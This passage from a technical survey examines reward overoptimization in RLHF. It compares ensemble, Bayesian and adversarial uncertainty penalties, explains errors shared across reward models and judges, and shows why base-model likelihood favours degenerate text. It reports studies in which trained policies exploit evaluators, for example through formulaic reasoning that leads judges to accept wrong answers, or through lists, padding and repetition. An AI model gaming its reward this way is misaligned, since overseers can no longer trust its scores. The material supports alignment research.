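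The variance rule also penalizes disagreement when the dissenting scores are higher than the rest. If the two dissenters had scored the output 8 instead of 0, the rule with λ = 0.5 would give it about 3.5, less than the 4 it would get if they had agreed with the others. The exact formula at β = 1 would give 4.2.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores aren't enough to determine the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, because with five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is 71% of the true variance. A small ensemble may also lack any model that would give a particular output a low score. If one in five reward models trained this way would do so, a five-member ensemble includes none of them about a third of the time, and no rule then reduces the output's score.

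The paper also sets the adversary's β equal to the coefficient on the policy's own KL penalty. That would remove one setting to tune, but the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not match. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues mostly used a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they set λ to 0.5 or 0.1. The paper that gives the formula suggests that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. It includes no experiments, so whether the formula's value works in practice is an open question.

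### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take roughly five times the memory and computation of one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces both by keeping the pretrained weight matrices fixed and training a small correction to each, the product BA of two thin matrices. Ensemble members can then share one large network. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that members trained this way were too alike for their disagreement to be useful.

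The remedy stacks the members' A matrices and adds to the training objective a bonus for a higher ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If two members each contribute one row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and √2 when they are perpendicular. The penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the members' scores minus the running average of that deviation, so an output with average uncertainty is not penalized.

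This makes the members' weights differ but doesn't ensure that their errors differ. The ranking loss in the paper also depends only on the members' average score, so members can disagree on the training data without increasing the loss. Their disagreement may not track the error of the average.

An ensemble takes even less compute when it consists of several scoring layers on one shared network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear scoring layers led to about the same gold reward as three separate models over 15 epochs of reinforcement learning.

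### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A single model can also estimate its uncertainty, if one treats its weights as unknown quantities with a posterior distribution. The simplest case concerns only the last layer. Let e be the embedding, the vector with which the network represents a prompt and output just before scoring them, and let the reward be φ · e, where φ holds the last layer's weights. Treat e as given and φ as uncertain. Training φ on comparisons is then logistic regression on the differences d = e(preferred) − e(rejected). The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over φ with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where

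H = aI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

Here, a is the precision of the prior, I is the identity matrix, and p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The variance of an output's reward is eᵀH⁻¹e.

Suppose the embedding has two features, length and number of citations, and a = 1. The data contain 400 close comparisons (p = ½) between outputs that differ by one unit of length and have the same number of citations. The entry of H for length is then 1 + 400/4 = 101, and the entry for citations is 1. An output with three units of length and no citations has a standard deviation of 3/√101, or about 0.3, while one with three citations and no length has a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation is high when an output has a large amount of a feature that the comparisons have not tested, provided the embedding represents that feature.

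Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply the same approximation to LoRA weights throughout the network, using the gradient of the reward in place of e. They subtract a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the reward. They also apply the method to each member of an ensemble and average the results, assuming the members' errors are independent. With five members, this assumption divides the variance by five. Averaging would not reduce an error shared by all five, and the penalty does not include disagreement between members.

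AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimization, replaces the posterior with a confidence region. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, consider all last-layer weights φ that satisfy

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b², with M = aI + Σ e eᵀ,

where φ̂ holds the trained weights and the sum runs over all outputs in the preference data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no φ in the region changes an output's reward by more than b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), which serves as the uncertainty. The theorem that places the true reward near this region assumes an infinitely wide network.

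M resembles H but sums over the outputs instead of the differences between them. If both outputs in every training pair are fluent, the comparisons provide no information about how much fluency is worth. Fluency still appears well measured under M, so the region can be too narrow in that direction.

Unlike methods that penalize each output separately, AdvPO looks for the one φ in the region that makes the whole policy look worst against a set of reference answers, such as answers that annotators approved. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's outputs minus the average embedding of the reference answers. The worst case deducts b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the policy's average reward. This is milder than a separate penalty for each output, because no single φ can be the worst for all of them. Deviations in opposite directions cancel in g, so they add nothing to the penalty. Their effects on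 average true reward also cancel if true reward is linear in the embedding. Otherwise, both kinds of output may be bad and the penalty will miss them.

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) of Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) learns uncertainty directly, by predicting both a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s for each output. The probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over a normally distributed score difference, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². A smaller standard deviation makes the recorded choice more probable when the model's ranking agrees with the label, and a larger one does so when it disagrees, so training increases the standard deviation where labels contradict the model. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the labels, the estimated uncertainty rose until about half were reversed,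 then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference.

This is a sensible response to inconsistent labels. But the outputs that a policy discovers during training have no labels, so the network extrapolates both its spread and its reward for them.

PURM does not use the spread itself as the penalty. It computes how much an output's reward distribution overlaps with those of outputs seen earlier in training:

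overlap = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))),

averaged over up to a million recent outputs and multiplied by λ = 10. Consider what this does if every earlier output has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. A new output with the same mean and spread has an overlap of 1, for a penalized score of −10. One with a mean of 4 and the same spread has an overlap of 0.14, for a penalized score of 2.6. The penalty has turned a lead of 4 points into one of 12.6. Even an output with a mean of −4 would beat the typical one, at −5.4. Shrinkage would pull extreme scores in, while this rule favours them until the policy produces them often enough to shift the comparison set. In the experiments, the overlap still worked better than the spread alone.

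Training methods that compare outputs within a group can also use uncertainty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several outputs for a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the output. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the group mean is 9. Their advantages are −0.15 and +1.66, so training discourages the good answer.

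In one method, the reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, which gives an interval for each output. Conformal prediction then calibrates the intervals on held-out data so that they cover a chosen share of the true ratings. Outputs with wide intervals get less weight in the policy update. A low weight mostly reduces an output's influence on the policy, whereas a penalty pushes the policy away from that output. The coverage guarantee requires new outputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but training soon changes the distribution of the policy's outputs.

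### How well the penalties have worked

The table shows how hard the main experiments optimized and who judged the outcome. PPO is proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Experiment | Policy; reward model | Optimization | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4B; five of 7M, 44M or 1.3B | Best-of-12,500 (8.4 nats); PPO, mostly 3,000 steps, once 10,000 | 7B gold model, which also labelled the training data |
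| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | 1.3B; five LoRA members on 350M | Reinforcement learning; overoptimized policies at about 50 to 100 nats | 6B gold model, which also labelled the training data |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.4B; 70M | Best-of-12,500 | 7B gold model, which also labelled the training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B; 7B | PPO; the AdvPO policy stayed at low KL divergence | 13B gold model that labelled the data; separately, GPT-4 with human labelling |
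| Sun and colleagues | 3B; 8B | PPO, to beyond step 960 | GPT-4o-mini |

Using the same gold model to label the training data and score the results keeps the experiment clean, but it makes the problem easier than learning from people. Human annotators have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, that every reward model trained on their choices can learn. In these experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the reward models can go wrong only by failing to match them.

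In that setting, Coste and colleagues found that all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score in best-of-n sampling by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed none up to 8.4 nats. The seeds evidently mattered, since one of the five models showed no overoptimization on its own, even though it had the highest validation loss.

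Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss of performance, and gold scores stayed close to their peak over the 10,000-step run. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With wrong labels in the data, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy was therefore avoiding outputs on which the members disagreed, as intended.

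The PPO plots run to a KL divergence of 150, estimated as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the two policies. This estimate is accurate only while the policies are close, so the plotted values can't be compared directly with best-of-n's KL divergence in nats, even though 150 looks far beyond anything best-of-n can reach.

Zhai and colleagues make the stronger claim that their penalty eliminated overoptimization. Their evidence comes from the summarization task, where they used four seeds and measured results with the same gold model that had relabelled the data. They also tested question answering with human labels and 7-billion-parameter models, and their policy again scored higher than one from ordinary training. Those scores came from a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on the same dataset, so it may have shared some of the biases it was meant to detect. The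 diversity bonus raised the larger reward model's accuracy only from 71% to 72% and did not improve the smaller one's.

The LoRA ensemble did badly when Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own method, AdvPO. They trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies. On summarization, AdvPO won 84% of comparisons and lost 16%. On dialogue, it won 65.5% and lost 19%. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the LoRA ensemble and reported the better one.

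AdvPO won 75% and lost 18% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on summaries, and won 31% and lost 20% on dialogue, with the rest ties. Much of the advantage on summaries came from the reference answers. When PPO received them too, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%. The last-layer uncertainty also worked as an ordinary penalty on each output, which won 50% and lost 30% against PPO on summaries. This is better evidence for the estimate itself because this method used no reference answers. In the experiment with a gold model, the estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward, while disagreement among three smaller models did not on summaries. But AdvPO kept its policy close to the reference policy throughout, so the experiment does not show how well the estimate would work further away.

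Yang and colleagues found that penalties based on the Laplace approximation raised gold scores in best-of-n sampling, and that combining them with an ensemble raised scores further. The two forms of penalty performed about equally. They show that unpenalized reinforcement learning can produce an answer that degenerates into "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance", which the reward model scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. They also report that their method reached the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

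Sun and colleagues provide the most informative comparison because they ran several methods in one setting, with a judge that was not used to train the reward models. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The untrained policy won 14.6% of the time.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
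| Ensemble, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the peak in win rate by 40% but hardly raised it, a much weaker result than the gains measured by gold models. PURM raised the peak by 5.6 points, but its win rate also declined afterwards. The timing of the peaks is measured in training steps rather than in nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, so a later peak may mean only that the penalty made the policy take longer to move the same distance. With a penalty weight of λ = 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

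Work from 2026 has not settled which uncertainty estimate to use. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO on three preference datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian methods on common measures and finds that the reward model's size and the model its training starts from matter most. One of its measures is the share of test pairs that a model ranks wrongly even though its confidence intervals for the two outputs do not overlap. These pairs are joint failures, but they come from a fixed dataset rather than from a search for such failures.

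## Errors that every reward model in an ensemble shares

Ensemble penalties work when reward models make different mistakes. If five reward models all score a padded answer 3 points too high, their scores are identical, so the variance penalty is zero and the lowest score is as wrong as the average. An ensemble's protection depends on how much of its members' error is shared and on how easily optimization finds outputs where the shared error is large.

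### Common and individual error

Write the error of member j on an output as

eⱼ = c + uⱼ,

where c is the same for every member and uⱼ belongs to member j alone. Suppose that all these terms are independent with mean zero, that each member's total error has variance σ², and that c accounts for a share ρ of it. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging J members leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by J:

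Var(mean error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent models whose average would be as accurate as this ensemble's:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores, contains no trace of c, because c cancels when the mean is subtracted:

E[disagreement] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

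If an ensemble has five members whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of the mean's error is 0.6σ² and the expected disagreement is 0.4σ². Averaging the five members therefore reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent models would. Adding more members can raise this effective number to at most 1/ρ, or 2.

The error variance of the mean and the disagreement always add up to σ². Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one that disagrees least therefore has the least accurate mean. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the error variance of the mean grows by half, to 0.92σ², while disagreement falls to a fifth of its earlier value. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bases its analysis on this split, in which averaging removes only the errors that cause disagreement.

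An uncertainty penalty is used to compare outputs scored by the same ensemble, so it could still work if the members disagreed more on the outputs where their mean is most wrong. But if the errors are normal and have the same variance on every output, the members' spread is statistically independent of their mean, and subtracting it only adds noise to the score. A penalty can help only if errors are larger on some outputs than on others. It can catch shared errors only if they are large on the same outputs as the members' individual errors.

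Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how closely an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error. They trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so that they could compute each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test on the human labels, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

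All the ensemble members started from one pretrained model, which Gleave and Irving suspected made them too similar. The correlation of 0.36 between the members' disagreement and their error also comes from ordinary summaries. Training pushes a policy toward outputs with high scores and low disagreement, where the correlation is probably weaker.

### What the members' scores leave undetermined

Afrin and Shihab prove that no rule using only the members' scores, including the minimum and the variance penalty, can recover the shared error c. Take any function h of the prompt and output that averages zero over the candidate outputs. If the true quality is q + h instead of q, and every member's error is lower by h, every score stays the same, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. For example, five models may all give a score of 4 to an answer worth 4, or to an answer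 worth 1 that they all overrate by 3. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

Researchers often use a stronger judge in place of true quality and subtract its scores from the ensemble's, but the judge also makes errors. If these are independent of the members' errors and have variance τ², the subtraction adds τ² to the common variance and leaves disagreement unchanged, so the judge's errors look exactly like errors that the ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab show that adding a second judge fixes this if its errors are independent of the first judge's, because the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors does not contain τ².

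Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, detect shared errors without outside evidence by assuming that exactly one of a claim and its opposite is true. They ask two language models about both claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the check doesn't require knowing which claim is false. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could certify an error rate of only 2% to 11%. It misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The method would be hard to apply to reward models because they score whole answers, which rarely have a natural opposite.

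The models' internal activations contain information about shared errors that their verdicts lack. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to find the errors among claims the models had jointly accepted. It ranked a wrongly accepted claim above a correctly accepted one 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, and 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets.

### How far an ensemble delays the problem

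Suppose that best-of-K sampling keeps the output with the highest mean score, and that the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winning score then exceeds the winner's true quality by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, leaving aside any error that is constant for the prompt. The loss of quality compared with the best of the K outputs is at most twice that. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, the limit on the overstatement is 3.7 for a single reward model, 2.9 for five members with ρ = 0.5, and 1.7 for five independent members.

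Since v equals σ²/J_eff, the log K that the search needs to reach a given limit is proportional to the effective number of members. If the search reaches the limit at 100 candidates with a single reward model, it reaches it at 100 to the power 1.67, or about 2,150, with the half-correlated ensemble of five. With an unlimited number of such members, it would need 10,000 candidates. With five independent members, it would need 10 billion, more than any best-of-n sampling could draw. Reducing the correlation therefore helps far more than adding members.

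Actual overstatement may be below these upper limits. The limits also depend on an assumption about the tails of the error distribution, and reward models may violate that assumption on strange outputs. The guarantee covers searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors stay within the same limits given the search's full history. Afrin and Shihab say that it does not cover policy training in which this condition fails. The condition is likely to fail when a policy has learned where the reward models err.

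Suppose a training procedure yields a somewhat different reward model on each run, and let r̄ be the average reward over all the models it could yield. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for policies trained with KL regularization on the mean of n such models. As n grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches that of a policy optimized for r̄, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble is therefore about as good as the true reward if r̄ equals the true reward, but if the procedure has a bias, adding models only makes the policy more like one that exploits the bias perfectly.

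The best policy weights each output by exp(r/β), so a shared overestimate of 3 points multiplies an output's weight by about 20 at β = 1 and 400 at β = 0.5, regardless of the ensemble's size. The convergence guarantee also weakens under strong optimization (small β). Its constant is exp(2M/β)/β in the worst case, where M is the largest reward in absolute value. For M = 4, that is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 18 million at β = 0.5.

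### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, every member started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether members that share less training also share fewer errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text each one saw. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The first two used human preferences, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another.

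The Bradley-Terry loss does not change when a constant is added to the scores of all responses to a prompt, so the minimum or variance of an ensemble's scores could reflect only these constants. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to preference training that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once one of the models was used to choose the outputs. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, while other models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Comparison with models from the same run therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate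 revealed by comparison with models from other runs, which may also have overrated the picks.

Ensembles of five showed the same ordering. A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preferences, judged whether the selected output beat one from the reference policy. For summaries at best-of-64 (at most 3.2 nats from the reference policy), the win rate was 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% for the mean of five with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for the mean of five pretrained separately. For dialogue at best-of-32, the rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean of the separately pretrained ensembles gave 89.5% for summaries and 79.7% for dialogue, slightly worse than no penalty. The penalty helped slightly with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries.

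Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and produced clear overoptimization. The table shows the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained on the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient means stronger optimization.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Shared pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
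| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At weak optimization, the four performed nearly the same. As optimization increased, the single reward model failed first, followed by the ensemble with shared pretraining. The diverse ensemble lost the least but still declined. The penalty did not prevent the decline, and at the lowest coefficient it did worse than the plain mean. On Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, the penalized diverse ensemble peaked at −0.25 and fell to −0.96, the same score as the most tightly constrained policy. With the largest reward models, the diverse ensembles showed no decline on either task at the coefficients tested.

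That last result depends on the T5 judge, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare outputs. Its comparisons also favored the ensembles' policies but showed more decline at high KL divergence than the T5 judge's had.

### Failures that the members rewarded together

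Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviors that the trained policies had learned and checked whether ensembling suppressed them. They compared policies that were each trained on one of five separately pretrained reward models with a policy trained on the mean of all five models' rewards.

In dialogue, about half of the ensemble policy's replies were lists. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data, so annotators had shown no obvious preference for them. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Here annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization exaggerated both. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with little information is unlikely to contradict the article. Ensembles helped least on this task, and pretraining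 the reward models separately made little difference.

The members shared some habits more fully than others. Only three of the five individual dialogue models led their policies to use lists about half the time, so a harsher rule than averaging their scores might have curbed that habit. All five pushed length in the same direction. The list habit also shows that clean labels are not enough, because five reward models can extrapolate in the same way from data that show no such preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest one reason is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data, where optimization takes the policy.

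### Penalties against the plain mean

Afrin and Shihab directly compared aggregation rules, using exact answers to measure quality. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and five judges scored the answers. Afrin and Shihab set aside 120 problems for the final test and tuned the rules on the rest.

The plain mean picked a correct answer on 12 of those 120 problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on the judges' error covariance each picked one on 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best single judge picked one on 9. About 44 of the problems had at least one correct candidate, so every rule failed on most of the problems it could have gotten right.

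The mean of five judges raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it clearly reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. Covariance weighting was the only alternative that did no worse than the mean at limiting this overstatement. In a separate test with four judges, the effective number of judges was about 1.5.

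The test was small, and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so a modest advantage for penalties could have gone unnoticed. Best-of-32 is also weak optimization, with a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the original model. Coste and colleagues found that penalties clearly beat the mean when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Random wrong labels mostly cause errors that differ between reward models, and penalties should work best on such errors.

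### Would more diverse members solve the problem?

These ensembles may share errors because their members were too similar. Five T5 models trained on the same preferences have almost everything in common, while a group built by different companies from different data might share far fewer errors. The pretraining experiment supports this, since even changing only the seed helped. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) adds further support with a test that gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers found against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, though those found against larger Qwen judges partly did.

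Measurements across model families are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, against a third by chance, and 42% among 349 models on another, against 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise agreement even between unrelated models. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. Replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate models may therefore reduce each member's errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

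In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine strong language models from seven families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Some of the correlation may reflect doubtful labels, because many of the questions are ambiguous and the answer chosen by most of 100 annotators was counted as correct. The result was nearly the same on RewardBench, which has fixed answers and tests whether a judge can choose the better of two responses. There, nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

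Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all. Letting the judges reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. If developers could lower the average correlation to 0.20, nine judges would be equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, but Kohli leaves open how to do that. Human annotators did better, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective members in groups of ten, though people evidently share errors too.

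An average correlation can understate the danger, because a policy can exploit the ensemble using only the outputs that every judge gets wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Suppose all nine were wrong together on the same share of a reference policy's outputs. A policy that produced only those outputs would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.051), or 3.0 nats, from the reference policy. If the judges erred independently at their measured rates, the divergence would be about 10 nats.

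Gorbett and colleagues explain why mixing families buys so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

An accurate second model reduces joint acceptance more than an unrelated one does. If both models have error rates of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. In tests on 15 models from five families, pairing models across families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activations, pairing across families raised joint acceptance from 8.4% to 8.9%.

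All these studies used fixed questions, whereas Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a mixed group of evaluators. They trained a Qwen model on grade-school maths problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The evaluators were the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging log-probabilities is already somewhat pessimistic, since one firm rejection lowers the reward sharply. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed late in training while the reward kept climbing, as it had when the policy was the only evaluator. The policy had found formulaic reasoning that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong answers.

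This is the most direct evidence, though it comes from one task and small models, and Rentschler and Roberts don't report how far the policy had moved in nats. It also shows why the transfer test with Qwen and Llama judges is only weakly reassuring. An output that one judge overrates may happen not to be overrated by another, but a policy rewarded by both can learn to produce outputs that both overrate.

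Outside evidence worked much better than additional evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the policy's own evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The policy could not predict which solutions an informed evaluator would grade, so empty reasoning was no longer reliably rewarded. Maths problems come with answers that can serve as this evidence. For open-ended writing, the evidence would have to come from people or other judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different families on open-ended prompts and found a correlation of −0.21 between their rankings.

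## Base-model likelihood as a novelty penalty, and the degenerate text it passes

An ensemble can agree on an output that every member overrates, so some defences set the reward models aside and measure only how familiar the output looks. The reference policy, or base model, provides a convenient measure because it already assigns a probability to every possible output. The novelty penalty is then

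u(x, y) = −log π₀(y|x),

which adds up how improbable each token is, given the text before it. Random strings and strange wording get a large penalty.

But bad text can also be very probable. Suppose an output repeats one phrase for 200 tokens and the base model gives each next token a probability of 0.95. The output's log-probability is 200 · log 0.95, or about −10 nats. Ordinary prose of the same length, at 3 nats per token, has a log-probability of −600 nats. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 6 points for the prose and 0.1 for the repetitive text, so the repetitive text gets the higher penalized reward unless the reward model scores it at least 5.9 points lower. Reward models do not always score repetition that much lower, and in experiments by Yang and colleagues on Bayesian reward models, one reward model gave a high score to a repetitive answer like this.

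### What the most probable text looks like

A loop with a log-probability of −10 turns up about once in 22,000 samples, so people who sample from a model seldom see it. In 2019, several groups examined what happens when a program searches for probable text instead of sampling. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts, here 16. Perplexity is the exponential of the average number of nats per token.

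| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token | Share ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 2.5 | 0.28% |
| Sampled from the model | 22.73 | 3.1 | 0.22% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.4 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.4 | 28.94% |

Over 200 tokens, the human text is about 420 nats less probable than the greedy text, so a likelihood penalty would treat the human text as more novel. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, so loops reinforce themselves. This held for almost every phrase they tried, including randomly sampled ones. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which would make very predictable text unlike human writing however good the model is.

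*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) measured the same problem in another model. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Welleck and colleagues blamed the training objective, which scores the model one token at a time on human text, never on passages it has written. Adding a loss that penalizes repeated tokens reduced the repetition.

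*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to find a translation model's most probable German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. That output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. Exact search is feasible because each added token lowers a text's probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Beam search produced decent translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, while exact search scored 2.1.

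A better base model may not solve this. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can rank worthless text first. Good answers split their probability among many wordings, while an empty or copied answer has only one. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten worthless texts instead. Each worthless text then has probability ε/10 and each good abstract about 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the worthless texts become the most probable outputs once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

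Yoshida and colleagues then used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. The response was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. LLaMA's non-empty responses mostly answered factual questions with a single answer. A likelihood penalty is therefore most misleading on open-ended tasks, where developers rely most on learned rewards.

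### Loops in recent models

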